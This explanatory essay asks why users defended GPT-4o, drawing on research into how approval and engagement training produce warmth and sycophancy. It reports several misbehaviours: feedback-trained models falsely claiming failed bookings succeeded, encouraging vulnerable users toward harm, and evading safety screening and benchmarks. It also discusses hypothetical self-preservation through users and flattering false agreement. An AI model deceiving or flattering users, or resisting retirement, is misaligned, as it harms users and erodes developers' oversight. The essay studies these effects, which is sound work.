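# Preference-trained warmth in chatbots as influence without persistent goals

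## What are the rival explanations of user loyalty to a chatbot?

Some people who talk with a chatbot for months grow attached to it and protest when the company behind it brings in a replacement. GPT-4o is a well-documented case. The American company OpenAI released this language model in May 2024 as the default in its chatbot service, ChatGPT, and withdrew it from the service in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Each time, users campaigned to keep it, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some observers conclude that the model was steering its users, while others see customers defending a product they liked. A third explanation is that developers train chatbots on users' approval, which favors warm and flattering replies, and people become attached to a model that gives them, even if the model has no aim that outlasts a conversation.

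### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024 and its retirement from ChatGPT. It was the default for 451 of those days, the longest run of any model excluding the original ChatGPT model. Many users had therefore known ChatGPT mainly as GPT-4o.

That run ended on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from its consumer apps. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. On August 8 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By August 12 all paying users had the model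 in their menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the removal on January 29. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers configure for their own purposes (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

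OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had incorporated what users said they liked about GPT-4o, and only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT has 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects that the percentage is based on some 800 million people, most of whom used the free service and could not select GPT-4o. On that base, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. The objection is fair up to a point. Only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share among them must have been higher than 0.1%, but OpenAI's notice does not give that share.

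The main petition to keep GPT-4o is on Change.org. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates it to April 2025 and reports over 13,000 signatures at the start of February 2026. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* links its start to the model's first withdrawal and reports 21,900 signatures shortly after the retirement. These counts roughly indicate the size of the protest but don't explain its causes. One supporter's comment on Change.org's topic page *4o* calls the model both a "professional writing partner" and "a treasured family member". An explanation of user loyalty has to account for both descriptions.

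### How developers build a chatbot

The three explanations disagree about what happens inside a chatbot, so it helps to know how one is made. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. At this stage, the model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent manner. Given a message from an unhappy person, it might continue with consolation, an insult, or more messages from unhappy people.

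Further training gives the model the manner of an assistant. Developers usually train it first on example dialogues and then on people's ratings. In a common procedure, people see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which replies people will like. The chatbot then writes replies, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Approval training* is a convenient name for all methods that train a model to give more of the replies people rate highly or prefer.

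Training raises a score called the *reward signal*. It can be the output of a model that predicts human ratings, or something simpler, such as the rate at which users click a thumbs-up button. The score determines the direction in which the program changes the weights. Nothing in the procedure requires the chatbot to want the score, though the word "reward" misleadingly suggests a creature working for a treat.

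A chatbot's weights stay fixed after training until the developer's next update, so every conversation starts from the same weights. Some services also store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which does not change the weights.

*Warmth* is a friendly, empathetic and personally attentive way of replying. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts or their interests warrant. A reply can have either one without the other. For example, a warm reply to a hopeless business plan may acknowledge the work that went into it and still advise against borrowing money for it, while a curt reply that praises the plan is sycophantic. *Attachment* is an emotional bond with a chatbot. People show it by seeking the chatbot out and by being distressed when they lose it.

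A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain input. A model that answers sad messages tenderly has a disposition, and it can have one without having any aim. A *persistent goal* is an outcome that a system represents, keeps across conversations, and pursues by changing its methods when circumstances change. If tender replies stopped bringing people back, a model with only the disposition would still be tender, while a model with the goal of bringing people back would try something else.

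### The steering account

On the steering account, the AI system itself pursues users' loyalty to gain something from it, above all its own continued operation. It builds attachment through flattery and shared confidences, and it encourages users to write to the company. People who hold this view can point to August 2025, when a company switched a model off, its users objected, and the model was running again within days. On their reading, the protest shows that the system's methods worked, and the system defeated the shutdown by acting through its users.

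This explanation requires more assumptions about the model than its rivals do. GPT-4o would have had to represent its own retirement as something to avoid, keep that aim across a vast number of separate conversations, and adapt when an approach failed. The August events are not evidence of this, because people who simply liked the model would have behaved the same way. In a weaker version, the model worked against its retirement in some conversations, for instance by offering to draft letters to OpenAI's staff, but not in most. That could well be true, but an aim that lasts for only one conversation is not a persistent goal.

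Better evidence would come from cases in which following instructions conflicted with staying in service. The #keep4o movement describes what may have been one, alleging that after the January notice OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is accurate, a system with the goal of staying in service would have had a reason to work around the instruction, while a system with trained dispositions would have followed it much as it followed others. The movement, which includes the model's most committed defenders, complains that the instruction turned the chatbot against its own users, and so attributes the steering to OpenAI.

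### The consumer-preference account

Many of the protesters describe themselves as customers. The roughly 1,200 supporters of a smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, wrote "as paying customers" that the choice of model belonged to them. On the consumer-preference account, people grew fond of GPT-4o only because it did something for them that its successors did less well. The model, on this view, had no more of an aim than a discontinued car has, and people protested because OpenAI withdrew a product they wanted and handled the withdrawal badly.

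Much of what users said fits this explanation. Willison quotes a Reddit commenter who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and whose work suffered under GPT-5. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. The reasons included value built up over long use, but also judgments about whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. A hashtag search finds campaigners, so the results describe the movement's arguments and can't be generalized to everyone who missed the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compares these users to those of Google Docs and Facebook, who also object when a familiar product changes. OpenAI also treated the liking for GPT-4o's "conversational style and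 warmth" as product feedback, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models.

The movement also rejects the charge that GPT-4o is sycophantic, which some reporting has treated imprecisely. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI called the model's style "overly flattering", but Wu traces that description to a single update in April 2025, which OpenAI rolled back. The movement calls GPT-4o a "cognitive prosthetic", especially for disabled and neurodivergent users, and cites its own survey of 604 people, 75% of whom reported more human connection. Because campaigners ran the survey during the campaign, the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. They do show that many of the people concerned do not think talk of manipulation describes them.

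Altman, quoted in Platformer, thought people's attachment to a chatbot felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber was less surprised, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people form strong feelings for cars and houses too. In the same article, the psychologist Stephanie Johnson attributed the attachment to feeling accepted, which is pleasurable in itself and which a chatbot can provide when no person does. A car cannot express acceptance because it does not reply to its owner. If Johnson is right, the consumer-preference account leaves out how the model came to give such accepting replies.

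The protesters say OpenAI meant users to become attached to GPT-4o. They point out that the company launched the model with a demonstration of an empathetic assistant, and that Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man in love with his operating system. But in saying this they concede that OpenAI helped create the attachment, which fits poorly with the view that users were simply customers who knew what they liked.

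### The selection account

*Selection* is a process that keeps or strengthens some variants because of their effects, whether or not anyone plans the result. On the selection account, approval training is such a process. Replies that pleased people scored higher, training made them more frequent, and users then became attached to the resulting model. For this to happen, the model needed only dispositions, not persistent goals. On this view, the protest shows that ordinary training can give a model defenders without anyone intending it.

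VentureBeat described the idea in November 2025 as a "loyalty loop": the more GPT-4o pleased people, the more they used it, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to defend it. The article says some researchers call this "emergent self-preservation", though they do not mean literal agency. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon took the users' protest as evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people so well that their behavior hindered its retirement. VentureBeat asserts that feedback training gave GPT-4o its style. That is a plausible starting point for the loop, but the article does not document which ratings OpenAI used or how much weight they carried.

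The selection account bundles three claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

- Approval training produces warmth. GPT-4o's manner might instead have come mainly from its written instructions, or from example dialogues that OpenAI composed with a friendly assistant in mind.
- Warmth produces attachment. People might instead have become attached through usefulness and habit, and 451 days as the default leave a lot of room for habit. Or lonely people may seek out warm chatbots, in which case the need for a bond comes before the warmth.
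- Neither step needs a persistent goal. Evidence that a model changed its tactics from one conversation to another in order to hold on to its users would tell against this.

Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the others. Platformer reports that about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco in August 2025 for Claude 3, a family of models from the rival company Anthropic. So people have mourned models other than GPT-4o, but we can't tell from the funeral whether ratings had made Claude 3 lovable.

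*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) examines the loss of warmth that users reported. Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm five times each on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies. The models' average empathy scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding risky advice (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy.

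That is probably too strong. The experimenters told every model to "be warm", which may have erased the difference in question, and the scores were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to appear. The GPT-4o they tested was a fixed version from August 2024, while OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT well into 2025, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models most protesters were complaining about. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked it against human experts. Still, the result is a useful caution that rated empathy may differ from the warmth people feel in a chatbot. Anyone who argues that approval training produces warmth, and that warmth leads to attachment, has to say which of the two they mean.

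Even if all three claims hold, people could disagree about whether to call the outcome "AI influence". Some reserve the word "influence" for intended effects, so they would say that a model without a goal influences no one, though its maker might. Others use the word whenever a system's trained behavior changes what people do, particularly when the change helps keep the system running. This disagreement could remain even if both sides accepted the same measurements of warmth and attachment.

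## How does training on user approval produce warmth and flattery?

The selection account starts from the claim that approval training makes a chatbot warm. The standard training method can do this even when raters only slightly prefer warm replies, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Researchers have a harder time establishing how much of the warmth and sycophancy in actual models came from ratings, because developers also train models on ordinary text and example dialogues, which both contain plenty of agreeable language.

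### From choices to rewards

The second model, which learns from raters' choices between two replies, is called a *reward model*. To turn the choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the gap between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

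The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the reply with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

If raters compare a warm reply with a plain one that contains the same advice, and 60% of them pick the warm one, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The choices of the other 40% only make this gap somewhat smaller.

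### From rewards to a manner of reply

When the chatbot is then trained toward higher reward, developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters saw. The program tries to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β lets the reward dominate. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for the inverse of this number, so a large β in their equations means strong pressure.) The best possible result has a simple form:

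new probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(reward / β), renormalized

"Renormalized" means divided by whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With only two kinds of reply, the result is easy to check. Call the starting share of warm replies q, the new share p and the reward gap g. The quantity to maximize is then

p × g − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

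Setting its derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + g/β, so training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by exp(g/β).

If a model starts out warm in 10% of its replies, the odds of a warm reply are 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. The odds become 6.4 to 1, so the model ends up warm about 86% of the time, far more often than the 60% of choices that warm replies won. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and the share of warm replies rises to 20%. With the same raters, a developer's choice of β determines whether their mild preference has a small effect or makes warmth the model's normal manner.

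This kind of training amplifies what the model already does, so the starting share of warm replies matters as well. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with 1% warm replies ends with about 37%, and a model that never gives a warm reply stays at zero.

The reward also depends on the user's message. If raters prefer tenderness toward a bereaved person and briskness toward someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, training raises the odds of a tender reply to the first and lowers them for the second. The model ends up with a disposition to vary its tone with the message.

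The calculation includes a message, the possible replies, their starting probabilities and their rewards, but no term for whether the person comes back for another conversation. It shows that a model can go from 10% to 86% warm without having an aim, though it doesn't rule out a large network picking one up during training. Real training only approximates the ideal result, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how a particular model will turn out.

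### What raters actually reward

The 60% in the example is invented. Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence about real raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, though they examined agreement rather than warmth. They analyzed human choices between pairs of replies in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset. They described each pair by 23 features and used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favored replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also favored truthful replies, so when a user is wrong, these two preferences conflict.

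Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines hh-rlhf and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so counting every preferred reply that agrees overstates the problem.

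Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' leanings become a reward for sycophancy. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting reply can create a reward gap between the two kinds. The gap depends on the average log-odds in those comparisons, not the number of wins. For example, an agreeing reply might beat nine different corrections 60% of the time each but lose to a tenth, excellent correction 99 times out of 100. It wins most of its match-ups and 54% of all choices, but the average reward of the corrections is still slightly higher because the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins. A training set with a few excellent corrections could therefore do much to protect a model from flattery, at least when training pressure is light. Under strong pressure, a few replies with extreme rewards can decide the outcome, because a reply's weight grows exponentially with its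 reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues and used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used the reward model to choose the best of several replies from a chatbot. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A chatbot that had gone through full reinforcement learning was nonetheless more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

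They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since someone who holds a misconception tends to like having it confirmed. Paid raters mostly judge replies to other people's messages, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is judging a reply to her own message.

### Flattery before preference training

Many researchers thought the rating stage was the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training. They gave each version three tests. The first counted how often the model dropped a correct answer under pushback, and the second counted how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated. The third measured "social" sycophancy, which includes emotional validation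 and avoiding direct advice, and is the closest of the three to the warmth that GPT-4o's users described.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example dialogues | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
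| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Social sycophancy rose most earlier, when the models learned to imitate example dialogues. In the terms of the worked example, that stage multiplied OLMo 3's odds of a sycophantic reply by about 4.6, and preference training multiplied them by about 1.4. The comparison is rough because the score averages several measures.

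Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The preference data did favor sycophancy, since the winning replies produced the pattern more strongly than the losing ones in all three model families. But example dialogues produced it about as strongly as preference data on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example dialogues as preference examples.

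By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, on a different test, more than doubled during preference training. The two results need not conflict, because the tests differ and a low rate can double without rising by many percentage points.

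*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the literature disagrees because researchers have used "sycophancy" for two behaviors, following a claim in the prompt and giving in when challenged during a conversation. The study gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained shifted toward B, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable stranger. When the user instead replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. The finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most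 confident in. This habit was already present after training on example dialogues, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

These studies weaken the simplest selection account, in which raters liked flattery and the model learned it from them. They do not show that human approval is unimportant, because the models they examined had little direct exposure to it. Blank and colleagues report that a GPT model judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and some of those for OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that advanced chatbots, themselves preference-trained, wrote a sizable part of the example dialogues. Human taste may have shaped those older chatbots and then reached the new models through the dialogues. Nobody can check this without the older chatbots' training records, which their developers keep private.

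### Training on thumbs-up ratings

An experiment can avoid the problem of tracing by starting with a well-behaved model and training it on approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single conversations marked good or bad instead of pairs of replies. These marks are similar to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that a chatbot service collects. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, a second language model rated the conversations as the users would, and KTO updated the chatbot on the best and worst of them before the next round.

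The conversations took place in four settings and lasted one or two turns:

- In therapy-talk, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them and even to offer advice on how to go about it.
- In booking-assistance, the model's booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
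- In action-advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The original model had behaved well, apart from some cases in action-advice and a good deal of political agreement. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

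In these first runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small minority of users give such feedback. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them in harmful behavior while giving everyone else suitable advice. Other cues in the text produced the same effect without a description that called the user gullible.

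The reward formula suggests that a model can target exploitable users without remembering or tracking any of them. Because the reward depends on the message, training shifts the replies to each kind of message separately, so the model only has to respond differently to different text. The share of exploitable users does not affect the ideal result, but a small share gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

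Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about successful bookings to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the screening model to recognize. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data even improved some scores while the model continued to encourage harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on such scores could release the model believing it was safe.

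The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy-talk to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). In some passages, the model wrote that it was willing to deceive users for the users' own benefit, and in a few it gave openly harmful motives. These passages would be evidence of intent within a conversation if they accurately described how the model reached its replies, but such text is not a reliable description of that process, and Williams and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from it.

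All of these users were simulated, and real people might not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority would need to do so, and that people have ordinary reasons to give misleading ratings: they enjoy validation, they rate a conversation before its consequences appear, and they can't see that a booking failed. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. Repeating the simulated experiment with the public would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

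This counters the claim that the experiment is irrelevant, but doesn't show how often the effect occurs in practice. A simulated user follows a prompt and rates consistently, while real people rate responses rarely and for various reasons. A company that trains on thumbs-up data, as OpenAI has done, combines it with other signals. The experiment shows that approval training can produce severe sycophancy in a model that had little of it in most settings. It provides less evidence about warmth, because the ratings depended on whether the chatbot supported the user, regardless of its tone.

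### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Warmth and sycophancy are separate by definition, but they may be hard to separate in training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b) to be warmer, then tested whether their answers were still correct. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no ratings, so the experiment tests the effects of warmth, not of approval training.

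The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 percentage points after controlling for task and model. Relative to the original models, errors rose by an average of 60.3% across the tasks.

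Percentage points are easy to confuse with percent changes. When an error rate rises from 10% to 17%, it rises by 7 percentage points, but the number of mistakes rises by 70%. The abstract of the *Nature* article gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the averages in its own results. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a much smaller claim.

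The gap between the warm and original models widened when users were sad or mistaken. When users expressed sadness, warm models made 11.9 percentage points more errors than the originals. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also added an emotional remark. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. In an example from the press release, a user says he thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replies that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invites the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and says that declassified documents support the escape.

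Any further training can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, Llama-8b, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. Shorter replies explained little of the gap in error rates.

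These controls are strong evidence that the style of the rewritten replies caused the errors, but they have limits. The cold version of GPT-4o needed gentler training settings than the warm one, so the two are not an exact match. It is also debatable whether warmth alone caused the errors, because the researchers' version of warmth included validating language along with empathy, informal wording and words like "we". Training a model to validate people already trains it partly to agree with them. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them, accuracy often fell too, but by less and not as consistently.

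The main consequence for the selection account is that raters can get false agreement without rewarding it. If they favor warm replies, and warm human writing usually avoids contradicting people, a model can learn to avoid contradiction along with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, and another is that raters reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. Their experiment doesn't decide between these explanations. They suggest training models on replies that disagree kindly, such as those of skilled therapists, but haven't tested whether a model trained that way would stay both warm and accurate.

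## How can a model trained one reply at a time end up suited to bringing users back?

Approval training rewards single replies without measuring whether the user comes back, so it cannot directly teach a model to seek return visits. Yet chatbot companies have reported that some newer versions bring people back more often than older ones. This may be partly because people return for replies they like. The other reason is that developers train several versions of a model and can choose which one to release based on how many users come back.

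### How far ahead a reward can look

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot can give either of two replies to users who have had a bad day at work. Reply A helps them plan a conversation with their boss. Of the users who get it, 60% click the thumbs-up button and 30% come back the next day. Reply B stops halfway through the plan and offers to finish it tomorrow. Of the users who get that one, 50% click thumbs-up and 40% come back. Training on thumbs-up clicks favors reply A because it doesn't use return rates. If reply A also had the higher return rate, the same training would bring more users back, but only as a side effect.

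Training on whole conversations can reward a reply for its effect on later messages. If the reward is the number of messages in a conversation, the model can learn to hold something back in its second reply because doing so tends to make the conversation longer. This reward still doesn't count anything that happens after the conversation ends. A reward across conversations would have to depend on whether the user returned, which makes it hard to use. The developer has to wait days or weeks for the result and then work out which of perhaps a hundred replies brought the person back.

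Developers can record what users do after each reply, train a reward model to predict it, and use the prediction to score new replies immediately. Training still works on one reply at a time, but the score reflects the user's predicted later behavior. If the reward model predicts return visits, reply B scores higher.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of rewards based on behavior. The team ran it on Chai, an app whose users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They labeled replies by what users did next. Under one label, a reply was good if the user kept writing, and under another, if the user did not press the button for a different reply. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app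 showed the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model the team had fine-tuned on literature. Its weights did not change during the test, so the whole effect came from choosing among replies it could already give.

In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users chatting on day 30 |
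|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not request a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been chatting on day 30, a rise of 30.3% would make it 13%.

The longest conversations did not bring the most people back. Predicting whether a user would accept a reply raised retention about twice as much as predicting whether she would keep writing, though it hardly lengthened conversations. The size of the difference is somewhat uncertain, since each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Still, the result suggests that satisfaction with single replies can bring users back weeks later, even without a reward for returning. The paper's abstract links the rise in retention to conversations up to 70% longer, but conversations were only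 16.8% longer in the test that produced the 30.3% figure.

Explicit ratings worked less well. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, lengthened conversations by 1.24%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so the top rating did little to separate good replies from ordinary ones.

Some companies that recommend posts have built rewards for what users do after a recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest introduced for behavior such as engaging more deeply in the same session or taking up new interests. Tests on users showed gains in engagement and retention, but the paper lists more sophisticated rewards for revisiting as future work.

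### Choosing between finished models

Before releasing an update, a company often runs an A/B test, in which it gives the update to a random group of users, leaves a second group on the current version, and compares the two. The test can cover days or weeks of behavior, including return visits, even if every step of training concerned a single reply.

Suppose a developer trains five candidates for each update, and their return rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The candidate with the highest return rate will on average be 1.16 points above the mean. If the developer releases it and uses it as the starting point for the next five candidates, each round adds another 1.16 points on average. Five rounds add 5.8 points, which would raise a 50% return rate to almost 56%. This can happen without anyone designing a habit-forming reply or any candidate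 representing the return rate.

The calculation assumes that the developer measures return rates without error. In a test with 2,500 users per candidate and a return rate near 50%, chance would shift each measured rate by about one point, as much as the real differences between candidates. The developer would sometimes pick a version that scored well by chance, and the average gain would fall to 0.82 points a round. With 250,000 users per candidate, this error would barely reduce the gain. A service as large as ChatGPT can easily run a test of that size.

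The other assumption, that each new version fully inherits the winner's advantage, is more doubtful. An OpenAI developer, cited in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, said that a model's personality shifts at random with every training run, so the company couldn't recreate GPT-4o's character. Random shifts provide differences to select from. An advantage from a lucky run is lost if the developer trains the next version from scratch, but it survives if that version starts from the winner's weights or learns from its replies. An advantage from a better training method survives as long as the engineers keep the method. If only half of each gain carried over and the tests were as noisy as in the small example, five rounds would raise the average candidate by about 2 points instead of 5.8.

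A developer who selects models for return visits also selects for any trait correlated with them. If warmth and return rate had a correlation of 0.5 among the candidate models, choosing the one with the highest return rate would raise warmth by an average of 0.58 standard deviations per round, even if nobody measured warmth.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. But the reinforcement learning trained only the last reply in each conversation and held the earlier turns fixed. The reward came mainly from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would find more engaging.

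Meta took return visits into account through A/B tests, which typically gave a new version to 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who had the current version. The measures included "engagement breadth", the average share of periods during the week in which a user was active, and "engagement depth", the amount of activity among those who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

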